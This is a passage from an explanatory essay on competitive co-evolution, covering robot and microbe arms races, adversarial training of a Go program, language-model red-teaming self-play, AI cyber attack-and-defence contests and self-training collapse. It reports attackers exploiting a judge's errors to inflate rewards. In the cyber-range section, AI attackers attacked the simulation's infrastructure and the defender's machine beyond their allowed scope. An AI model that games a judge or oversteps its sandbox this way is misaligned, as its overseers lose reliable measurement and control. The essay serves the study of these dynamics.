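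A year later, Nolfi and Floreano published their experiments with predator and prey robots. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), a predator scored 1 if it touched the prey and 0 if it didn't, and the prey scored the reverse. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that competition doesn't guarantee continuous improvement, because the populations can cycle between strategies that give only a temporary advantage. In the same experiments, robots trained with an archive sometimes lost to robots trained without one.

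Miconi's thesis attributes this to a loss of variety. The second champion to enter the archive makes up half of it, but the hundredth makes up only 1%. As the archive grows, training against it becomes increasingly like training against a fixed set of opponents.

The thesis uses this case to distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past opponents) and global progress (against all possible opponents). *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009) makes the same distinction. Selection directly produces only local progress. Keeping an archive of past opponents in the current contest turns local progress into historical progress. No method can enforce global progress this way, because it would have to test against opponents that nobody has seen.

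Which of two competitors is better depends on the opponents used to compare them. Suppose A beats everyone except Z, and Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but few people would prefer Z.

Historical and global progress can also conflict. Miconi cites a proof by Sevan Ficici that, if "better" means a higher average score, perfect historical progress can lead away from the best strategy overall. For example, a filter that blocks all three kinds of spam seen so far ranks above one that blocks only two, even though the second might block more of the kinds nobody has sent yet.

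Training against randomly generated opponents would avoid this bias towards the past. But random opponents never improve, as *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* notes, so they can't prepare a system for strong opponents.

### Rewarding less than total victory

A hall of fame helps with forgetting, but fixing disengagement requires selection to keep attackers that still lose sometimes. Cartlidge's solution, "reduced virulence", gives the highest score to attackers that win often but not always. The name refers to parasites, which may do badly if they harm their hosts too much.

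A simple scoring rule with this property is

score = 2x/v − (x/v)²

where x is the share of contests an attacker wins and v is the share that earns the most. With v = 0.75, an attacker that wins three quarters of its contests scores 1. One that wins everything scores 0.89, the same as one that wins half. The attackers that still lose sometimes now leave more descendants, and the defenders keep getting a signal. With v = 1, the rule ranks attackers in the ordinary way.

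Cartlidge tested reduced virulence on an abstract number game, a coin-tossing game and sorting networks. It kept populations engaged in both simple and complex problems and did better than the only known alternatives. Combined with methods that preserve diversity, it also counteracted mediocre stable states. If the virulence setting, v, is too low, however, selection favours weak attackers. At v = 0.5, a competitor that wins every contest scores the same as one that wins none. Cartlidge therefore also tried adjusting v during a run.

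Only someone who sets the rewards can use this remedy. A mail company can train its own spam generator to lose to the filter sometimes, but a real spammer is paid for delivered mail and has no reason to do the same.

How quickly each side affects the other can also matter. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics on a deformable landscape*, Ebner, Watson and Alexander simulated 20 species as points that try to climb uphill while their weight presses the ground down. In one set of runs that started on flat ground, the species spread out and almost stopped moving when the ground sank immediately. With a delay of two steps they could fall into cycles, and with a delay of 50 steps they raced across the landscape in a group. Ebner and colleagues call this last result an arms race, but it isn't evidence of escalation, because the species kept moving without getting any higher and the model has no separate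 measure of capability.

### Longer runs with robots

More recent robot experiments do show escalation. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes simulated predators and prey that evolved for 150,000 generations, with 80 robots on each side. Their scores against current opponents stayed fairly stable, much like the constant 50% in the spam example. But cross-time tests at intervals of 10,000 generations showed that robots had generally improved against past opponents. Later robots also did better than earlier ones against opponents from future generations, which neither had trained against.

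These robots trained with the Generalist method, which keeps no archive. In the version that *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* tested, the program copies ten robots, trains the copies for 20 generations against ten difficult opponents, and then tests them against all 80 opponents. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better on this wider test, so the program discards improvements that work only against the training opponents.

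In that comparison, the researchers ran each of four methods ten times, for 75 billion simulation steps per run. All four methods led to global progress in the long term, but the three that used archives also sometimes slipped back. The researchers then tested the best robots from every run against one another and scored them from 0 to 1. Predators averaged 0.57 with the Generalist method and 0.28 with the plain hall of fame, while prey averaged 0.72 and 0.51.

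Even the champions had weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective against most prey, but when a particular prey robot moved back and forth, the predator spun harmlessly on the spot. A robot with high transitive strength can still have a flaw that the right opponent exploits every time. The comparison also does not show whether the improvement would continue without limit, so it is evidence of escalation but not of runaway growth.

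### Digital Red Queen

The experiments described so far used blind mutation. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) let a language model write the new variants. Their programs compete in Core War, a game from 1984 in which small programs called "warriors" share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Because the memory doesn't separate code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions and make it crash. Some warriors scatter "bombs" through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for their opponent before attacking.

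Each run starts from one warrior written by a human. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, proposes new warriors and modifies existing ones, and the simulator scores them in battles with earlier champions. The best one becomes the next champion, and the older champions never change. The score depends on how long a warrior survives and how few others survive with it, so it also reflects how badly a losing warrior lost. Within each round, the algorithm also keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type to preserve diversity. When Kumar and colleagues removed this step, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

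They first tried a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. A program that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of them on average. Evolution produced specialists that, between them, beat 89.1% of the human-written warriors and beat or tied with 96.3%. But the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%, so most had learned to exploit one opponent.

Kumar and colleagues then did 96 runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and varied how many past champions a new warrior had to fight. To detect cycling, they counted the sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Across all runs, there were 77% fewer of these sets when new warriors fought ten past champions than when they fought one. This agrees with the theory that keeping more past opponents suppresses cycles, although keeping ten didn't eliminate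 them.

The warriors also became more general, measured as the share of a fixed panel of 317 unseen human-written warriors that a program could beat or tie. Average generality rose over the rounds for every length of history, including a history of one, so escalation here didn't require an archive of opponents. But every round began with all previous champions as possible parents, so even the runs with the shortest history could reuse old tactics.

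The rise on an outside panel is good evidence of escalation, though a single lineage plays both sides. The warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round, so this isn't runaway growth. Some of the slowing is built into training against a full history, because each new champion is a smaller share of the opposition. As a rough illustration, suppose each round's gain is proportional to the newest opponent's share. The total gain is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or about 2.9 after 10 rounds, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. This growth is logarithmic, so it never stops, but each further gain of about 2.3 takes ten times as many rounds.

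Two other features of the design would have hidden or prevented runaway growth. Generality can't exceed 100%, and one of the evolved warriors printed in the paper already beats or ties with about 85% of the human-written ones. More importantly, the language model stayed the same throughout, so better warriors gave it better material to work on but didn't improve its programming ability. Larger models didn't significantly improve results in preliminary tests, though those tests predate the much stronger models of late 2026.

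Kumar and colleagues also found that warriors from independent runs became more alike in their results against the human panel, while their source code remained as varied as before. The effect is weak and appears only in statistics over many runs. On the fitted logarithmic curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The effect still matters for measurement because researchers usually estimate global progress with opponents from separate runs. If those runs tend towards the same behaviour, the opponents cover less of the range of possible tactics than one would expect from their number.

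### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

Biologists can run cross-time tests on microbes because they can revive frozen samples and test them against opponents from earlier or later generations. The best-studied pair is the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. Here, escalation means that the bacteria evolve to resist more kinds of virus and the viruses evolve to infect more kinds of bacteria. The alternative is fluctuating selection, which includes cycling and in which resistance and infectivity change without any lasting direction.

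Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, tested whether the food supply affects which occurs, escalation or cycling. They grew six populations of bacteria and viruses with plenty of nutrients and six with a tenth of that amount, moving each to fresh medium every 48 hours, twelve times in all. They sampled 20 bacteria and 20 viruses from each population at six time points, then tested every virus on every bacterium from the same population, for 14,400 pairings per population.

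With plenty of nutrients, five of the six populations showed escalation, with viruses infecting bacteria from the past more easily than bacteria from the future. With few nutrients, only two of six did. In three others, resistance and infectivity varied significantly over time but in no consistent direction. On average, infectivity and resistance varied about as much with few nutrients as with plenty, so an observer could not have told from the amount of change alone whether the two sides were escalating.

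The likely explanation is that bacteria resistant to many viruses tend to grow more slowly, which matters more when food is short. If resistance slows growth enough, less resistant bacteria take over again whenever the threat from viruses weakens. But scarce food also means fewer bacteria and fewer encounters with viruses, which makes resistance less useful. A mathematical model in the same paper produces fluctuations from either cause, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

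Running an experiment for longer has a similar effect to limiting food. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011) followed the same bacterium and virus for longer and found that the arms race slowed down while fluctuating selection became more important. A researcher who stopped early would see only the escalation. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a review, attributes the change to resistance, which reduces the bacteria's fitness more as it accumulates. It adds that the generalists from short experiments are typically weaker than their ancestors. In Richardson's terms, restraint increases as capability grows.

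Escalation also seems to be less common outside the laboratory. Lopez Pascua and colleagues cite work in which the same bacterium and virus evolved in soil, where the fluctuations appeared from the start and resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness far more than in laboratory medium. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that viruses on horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. One would expect this if viruses lose old abilities as they gain new ones.

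A changing environment can also hold back escalation. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps* reports that rapidly moving microbes back and forth between rich and poor medium limited the arms race by making it harder for a useful mutation to spread through the whole population.

Some arms races end because one side can't adapt to the other's defence. In early experiments with *E. coli*, reviewed in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, coevolution stopped after half to one and a half cycles of defence and counter-defence. The bacteria changed the surface molecules that the virus attaches to, and the virus couldn't evolve a way around this. Richardson's equations can't produce this outcome because they assume that each side can always respond to the other.

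### What a sandbox leaves out

The programs in these experiments can't leave the contest. Kumar and colleagues chose Core War partly because its programs can't run outside the simulator. When the language model's warriors exploited quirks of the simulator, such as numbers that grew extremely large, the researchers changed the code, which was reasonable because they wanted to study Core War. But a spammer who can't beat a filter may break into a trusted account instead, and nobody can declare the move invalid. Experiments that remove such exploits can't show how often real competitors switch to a different kind of attack.

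The robots could train for 75 billion steps because losing does little harm in a laboratory. An attacker on a live system may get only a few hundred attempts before someone blocks the account, and a defender may learn about a successful fraud weeks later. A generation therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days or months. The experiments can suggest which patterns to expect, but not how soon they would appear.

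The absence of runaway growth in these experiments is also weak evidence about AI, because the way of producing new variants stayed roughly the same throughout, whether it was random mutation or a fixed language model. AI developers now use their models to write code and help with research, so a gain in capability can speed up the search for the next one.

It is also unclear what corresponds to the slower growth of bacteria that keep an old defence. A mail provider can store an old rule for almost nothing, which would favour longer escalation than in the microbes. But every rule also blocks some genuine mail, and those errors add up as the rules accumulate. If they become harmful enough, the provider will drop old defences as the bacteria do, and old tactics will start to work again.

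## Experiments in which AI attackers and defenders train together

AI developers often train one system to attack another so that the second can learn to resist. Repeating this could produce a defender that even newly trained attackers rarely beat. The two systems could also keep adapting to each other indefinitely, or reach a stalemate in which neither improves.

### Nine rounds in Go

In the clearest early test, in 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacking program. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then captured the whole ring.

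Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to train this weakness away. They alternated two steps for nine rounds:

1. The defender, a copy of KataGo, plays 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, which preserves its ordinary skill. Its training stops when its win rate levels off.
2. A new attacker trains against a frozen copy of that defender. It can check what move the defender's network would suggest in any position, but it can't see the network's parameters. Its training stops when it wins most games at a chosen difficulty or when the budget runs out.

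The difficulty of beating the defender depends on how far it searches before each move, measured in visits. KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. The table gives the computing used in each round, in days on one graphics processor (GPU), and the highest number of defender visits the attacker trained against.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits |
|---|---|---|---|
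| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each new defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing overall.

In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new attackers did poorly against defenders that used 16 visits or more. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also beat all the earlier defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had simply got stuck. Someone who stopped after round 8 might have wrongly concluded that the defender had become robust.

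The results of the cross-time test look like escalation. Defenders generally beat all earlier attackers, and attackers did better against older defenders than against newer ones. The defenders also had an accidental archive of past opponents, because their training data still included games from every previous round.

The final defender did less well against outside opponents. Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers that had never met the intermediate defenders. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games against the final defender when it used 512 visits, and training the first took less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender. When the defender searched further, using 4,096 visits, they won only about 5% of games, so the defence did help at that setting. However, the defender had become weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of ordinary games to the original KataGo network.

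Almost all the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. A human amateur who understood one could counter the others, but the defender seems to have learned each variation separately.

KataGo's public version went through a similar sequence, but different groups trained the attacker and the defender. KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022, but by May 2023 a retrained attacker was winning 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 65% against the December 2023 version. The developer added that attacker's positions to the training data, and its win rate against the May 2024 version fell to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days adapting an older attacker, which won 75% of its games. The researchers told the developer what they had found, so the two sides weren't really enemies.

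Changing the type of neural network hasn't removed the vulnerability either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the design behind language models, and it lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid design, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays its equal may never have a reason to explore the positions attackers exploit.

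Go should favour the defender, since the attacker has few legal moves and the winner is clear. But the defender couldn't adapt while the attacker trained. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence might do better if it updated at the same time.

### One language model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, let both sides update together. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model as attacker and defender:

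1. The model receives a request from a dataset in which half the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. As the attacker, it rewrites the request to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. Half of the requests skip this step.
3. As the defender, it answers the request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A second model, the judge, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
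5. The defender gains points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and loses points for the opposite. The attacker gets the same score with the sign reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum.
6. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, updates the shared model from both roles' scores.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Training also gives small rewards for using the right format and, for the attacker, for preserving the intent of the original request.

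Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender will answer every possible prompt safely. Suppose a harmful answer scores −1 for the defender, a refusal scores 0, and other safe answers score 0 or more. If some prompt produces a harmful answer, the attacker can send that prompt every time, and the defender will always score −1. But the defender could then score higher by refusing everything, so the two weren't at an equilibrium.

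The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, a limit stated in the paper's appendix, and learners in zero-sum games can cycle around an equilibrium indefinitely. "Safe" means only that the judge rates the answer as safe. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually choose their answers partly at random. If a helpful answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1, a prompt that produces each half the time averages 0. That is no better for the attacker than a refusal, so an equilibrium could include such a prompt.

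Liu and colleagues also trained each role alone to test whether training both helps. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender came to use a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. When both roles trained, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning.

A defender that trained alone on a fixed set of attacks soon became nearly perfect against them but did less well on new ones. On one difficult benchmark, a mid-sized model gave harmful answers to 74% of adversarial requests before training, about 50% after defender-only training and 37% after Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam did better overall across the 14 safety benchmarks, though not on every measure.

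These defenders were still far from robust. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several messages, succeeded 76% of the time against the original model and 66% after Self-RedTeam training. The training covered only single messages, but PAIR, which attacks with single messages, still succeeded 11% of the time.

The figures above are for a model whose training also included ordinary conversation. Without that part of the training, the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 37% to 21%, much as the Go defender lost some of its ordinary strength.

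During training, the share of the defender's answers that were harmless rose to almost 100%. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the game was moving toward the safe equilibrium, but disengagement would produce the same result. PAIR attacks still sometimes succeeded, which suggests that the defender's record in training overstated its robustness. Training lasted only 200 steps, or a few hours, which is too short to show where the process would end.

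### Whether attacks stay varied

A defender can only learn from the attacks it encounters, so a loss of variety could lead to collapse. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model and a separate defender model together in three runs of 12 rounds each. By the end, the attacks were 61% to 63% as diverse as those of the untrained attacker, but their success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

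This is compatible with the result from Liu and colleagues, who compared their co-trained attacker with one that had trained alone, not with an untrained one. Co-training could preserve more variety than training alone and still lose a lot of it. The designs also differed in that Tava rewarded only success, while Liu and colleagues let the attacker reason privately. Without that reasoning, its diversity was the lowest of all.

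The narrowing took time to appear. In two of Tava's three runs, diversity rose at first, in one case to 166% of its starting level after two updates. If the experiment had been shorter, co-training might have seemed to make attacks more varied.

Tava's attacker also pulled ahead of the defender it was training with. Its typical success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. But the training schedule may explain this. In each round, the attacker was updated twice, each time on 1,536 attacks, while the defender was updated once, on at most 64 successful attacks. The defender was also a smaller model. A different schedule might have favoured the defender, so the result is weak evidence about which side would lead if the two models had separate owners who chose how often to train them.

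Training an attacker against several opponents can keep it from specialising. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker against a varied group of defenders that were all learning at the same time. The run used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker could test drafts on a defender before submitting one, and it often saw the probability the defender had assigned to each word of its reply. This detailed feedback should make disengagement less likely.

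Wallace and colleagues report that training was stable and that the attacker kept adapting as the defenders improved. The defenders became more robust on tests that weren't part of training. The finished attacker could still break every earlier model up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6.

They expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will then help make the next model more robust. That would be escalation, but not necessarily runaway growth.

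An attacker that keeps retraining may also forget tactics that used to work. *DARWIN* (2026) raises this concern about earlier methods, including *MAGIC* (2026), in which separate attacker and defender models take turns training. DARWIN instead keeps a growing list of tactics outside the model, removes redundant ones, and trains a separate filter to protect the target. The list resembles an opponent archive but stores tactics rather than whole opponents.

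### When the judge is wrong

Most of the language model experiments use another model to judge who won, whereas in Go the rules determine the winner. An attacker can therefore improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a case in which the attacker's reward kept rising while its prompts gradually turned into harmless requests, which the judge still counted as successful attacks. A defender trained on these prompts would learn to resist harmless requests.

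Which side appears to be winning can also depend on the measure. Over the three rounds of *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, but the attacks' average score for being convincing fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.83 and then 2.38. *CHASE* interprets a fall in the change per round, from 23 to 10 percentage points, as a sign that the contest is converging. Two numbers are weak evidence of convergence, as the borderline cases of Richardson's equations illustrate.

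Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge and found that it still improved according to the original judge. They also ran tests in which other models judged whether attackers succeeded, and used benchmarks with fixed labels. These checks make it unlikely that the gains came entirely from one judge's quirks, though several judges could share a blind spot.

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents an arena in which any attacker and any defensive filter can compete over a shared target model. Between rounds, both sides can receive hints based on the previous results, so they can adapt without retraining. The target is given invented secrets so that the judge can check whether a leak is real. The arena also scores the target's response to blocked attacks without delivering it. Otherwise, a strong attack that the filter stopped would look the same as a weak one, and even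 a correct verdict could credit the wrong side.

In one 30-round test by Shen and colleagues, a deliberately minimal filter had a perfect defence rate without blocking anything, because the target model refused all 30 attacks by itself. They therefore also report the share of rounds in which the filter stopped something, which was zero in this test. Their experiments check the scoring and don't show whether long contests lead to escalation.

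### Attackers and defenders on simulated networks

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested whether AI gives attackers an overall advantage in computer security, using contests in which AI agents tried to break into machines and to protect them. Defenders patched weaknesses in 54.3% of attempts, while attackers got in 28.3% of the time. But patching is easier when the service doesn't have to keep working. Defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15.2% when they had to stop every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

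That result is the source of the claim that AI gives offence no significant advantage. The experiment didn't detect a difference under those two conditions, which is weaker than showing that the sides are equal. Which side comes out ahead also depends on the definition of a successful defence, since defenders were clearly ahead under the loosest one. Nobody can repeat the contests exactly, because the company that ran the platform has discontinued it.

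*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) pitted models against each other in similar matches, and 40% to 50% of results were ties. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models were about equally capable, but it also notes a striking lack of successful attacks. Two sides that can't break into anything will tie however well they defend. Attackers stronger than these 2025 models might produce fewer ties.

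*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) used larger simulated networks and measured how much an active defender changed the result. The attacker and the main defender ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 targets without a defender, and 18 to 21 when a defender protected a single machine. With a defender on every machine, or one defender in control of them all, it captured none.

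The defenders on the 30-machine network achieved some of that success by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. This would have counted as a failure in any earlier contest that required the defender to keep services running.

In tests on two more realistic networks, the attacker won on one and the defender won on the other. On a simulated company network, the attacker took control of 11 of 13 machines in about four hours when it was alone. Against a defender, it needed 12 hours to take six machines, but those six were enough to control the network. The defender had changed the passwords but had badly protected its own monitoring system, which had recorded the new ones.

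On a simulated military network, the attacker eventually took control of the whole network when it was alone but gained nothing against a defender. Part of the difference is that the attacker had more time when it was alone. It had about 48 hours over several sessions, and it took over only three machines in the first four-hour session. When there was a defender, the researchers stopped after about seven hours because the attacker was making no progress.

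A smaller model also held the attacker to zero on the military network but, as in the ACEA test, the perfect score was weak evidence of the defender's skill. The model had placed many of its protections in the wrong parts of the network, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the result mainly to security measures that were already there. On the company network, which lacked such measures, the same model made no difference to the number of machines lost.

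The experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't test whether attacker and defender co-evolve toward an equilibrium, as the researchers describe. The agents reacted to each other during a session, but the researchers didn't train later versions on what had happened. Most comparisons also rely on a single run. On the two realistic networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start, as well as administrator passwords and a full network map that the attacker lacked. The researchers consider the extra knowledge realistic because organisations know their own networks, but a real defender rarely knows when an attack will begin.

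The researchers also had to restrict the attacker. In early runs, attackers that couldn't get past the defender attacked the simulation's infrastructure and the defender's machine. The researchers separated the two sides' machines and added explicit limits to the attacker's instructions, which no real defender could do.

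## Experiments in which language models set each other's training problems

Two language models can also train together by having one, the proposer, write problems for the other, the solver, instead of attacking it. The solver tries to solve these problems, which are near the limit of what it can do, and reinforcement learning then updates both models.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model in both roles, with different prompts. In the simplest version of their task, a round has five steps:

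1. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. If it works, its output becomes the correct answer.
3. As the solver, the model sees the program and the input and tries several times to predict the output.
4. The solver earns a reward for each correct prediction. If a share p of its attempts succeed, the proposer earns 1 − p, but it earns nothing if p is 0 or 1.
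5. Both rewards update the model, and the next round begins.

As the solver improves, old problems earn the proposer less reward, so it has to find harder ones, and these give the solver something new to learn. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes the same feedback in a system that trains on search questions. Nobody has to supply problems or answers, so training can continue after human-written problems run out. Zhao and colleagues write that the loop can repeat indefinitely. It is also a fairer test of runaway growth than the Core War experiment, because each gain changes the model that has to produce the next one, while the language model that wrote the Core War programs never changed.

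The two roles are partly cooperative, because a proposer earns nothing from a problem that always defeats the solver, whereas a spammer would benefit from a filter that failed every time. Cartlidge's reduced virulence works similarly. This should make disengagement less likely. But if nothing outside the pair checks the answers, cooperation also allows a kind of collapse in which both score well on problems that teach the solver nothing. Real opponents would find it hard to collapse this way when the outcome is decided outside the pair, as it is when a customer does or doesn't fall for a spammer's message.

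### Early gains and early peaks

Absolute Zero improved scores on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The larger gains in larger models raised hopes that the method would keep working at greater scale.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined the two smaller sizes and were less optimistic. The trained models did better than the originals when both had a few attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the originals did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. So the training may mostly have made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

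*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside check on answers. The solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for repeating itself. It therefore earns most when half the answers match. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched.

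A model with 4 billion parameters rose from an average of 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Both stayed well above their starting scores, but Huang and colleagues found that greater size only delayed the decline.

They also ran what amounts to a cross-time test. They took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treated the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as the truth, and measured the percentage each solver got right:

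| Questions from | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Round 2 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Round 3 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

Every solver does worse on later questions, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the proposer was writing harder ones, though some of these questions may be badly worded rather than hard. But the three solvers score nearly the same. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the third solver's small advantage could be chance.

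Meanwhile, the majority answer became less reliable. It matched GPT-4o's answer on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that Huang acknowledged this decline as a fundamental problem for models that train themselves. The solver is more likely to get harder questions wrong, so as the proposer writes harder questions, more of the answers the solver learns from are wrong.

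### What happens without a training gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that controlling which problems enter the training data matters more than designing a better reward. They select problems with a training gate. In their main task, which follows the Python task above, the gate runs each proposed program twice and admits it only if both runs succeed and give the same output. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters the data.

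Pu and colleagues varied the gate and both rewards:

- The solver earned its reward either for matching the program's real output ("truth") or for agreeing with its own other answers ("agreement").
- The proposer earned more when the solver did badly. The correct answer for this purpose was either the real output ("truth") or whatever output the proposer had claimed ("own claim").

They tested seven of the eight possible combinations on a model with 4 billion parameters, for up to 700 steps. They then repeated all seven on a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The untrained model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language. After training it was:

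| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truth | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Truth | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Truth | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, accuracy rose to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the gate, but fell below 0.01 without it, whatever the reward. The result in the third row is particularly surprising because neither reward there uses the ground truth, and the gate checks only that a program runs consistently, not that the solver's answer about it is correct.

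The solver's two rewards failed in different ways. Under the agreement reward, the solver answers each problem 16 times, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that match it. If ten answers are "7", which is wrong, and six are "8", which is right, the wrong answer earns 10/16 and the right one 6/16, so training makes "7" more common. Eventually all 16 answers are "7" and earn the full reward. The training method learns from differences in reward within the group, so learning then stops. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its true accuracy was close to 0.

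In Python, solvers trained with the truth reward but no gate failed because the proposer wrote programs with no dependable answer to learn. The output of these programs depended on things like random ordering or how the computer displays decimals. The artificial language can't express such programs, and solvers trained in it with the same reward and no gate stayed near their starting accuracy. So the claim that no reward is enough without a gate holds for Python, but not for an environment that already rules out ambiguous problems.

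The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises the study as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the link between reward and truth fails. The table doesn't support the claim about the link between reward and truth, since both gated runs with an agreement reward were stable.

### A truthful proposer can make things worse

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python runs collapsed sooner when the proposer had access to the correct answers. The solver did not receive those answers. Pu and colleagues call this result the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that a proposer with this access concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, and that these are the easiest for the solver to reach a consensus on.

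The speed difference was observed, but the explanation for it is closer to a hypothesis. Elsewhere Pu and colleagues say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, which counts against that explanation. The gated runs trained only on clean programs and didn't collapse. On the artificial language, the run with the truthful proposer also ended up better, at 0.38 against 0.18. The paradox is therefore good evidence that checking one side doesn't protect the other, but weaker evidence that a truthful proposer generally does more harm.

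### How much leakage is too much

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested a leaky one, which let through a fixed share of the problems it should have rejected. They used the setup in which neither reward depends on the truth. With no leakage, the gap between training reward and true accuracy was 0.16. At 5% leakage the gap rose to 0.44, but accuracy on separate validation problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but fell to 0.004 at 40%. The gap widened at much lower leakage than it took for validation accuracy to collapse, so it might serve as an early warning.

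The problem appeared later in a broader average over several kinds of task. At 40% leakage, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had almost completely lost the ability it was training on.

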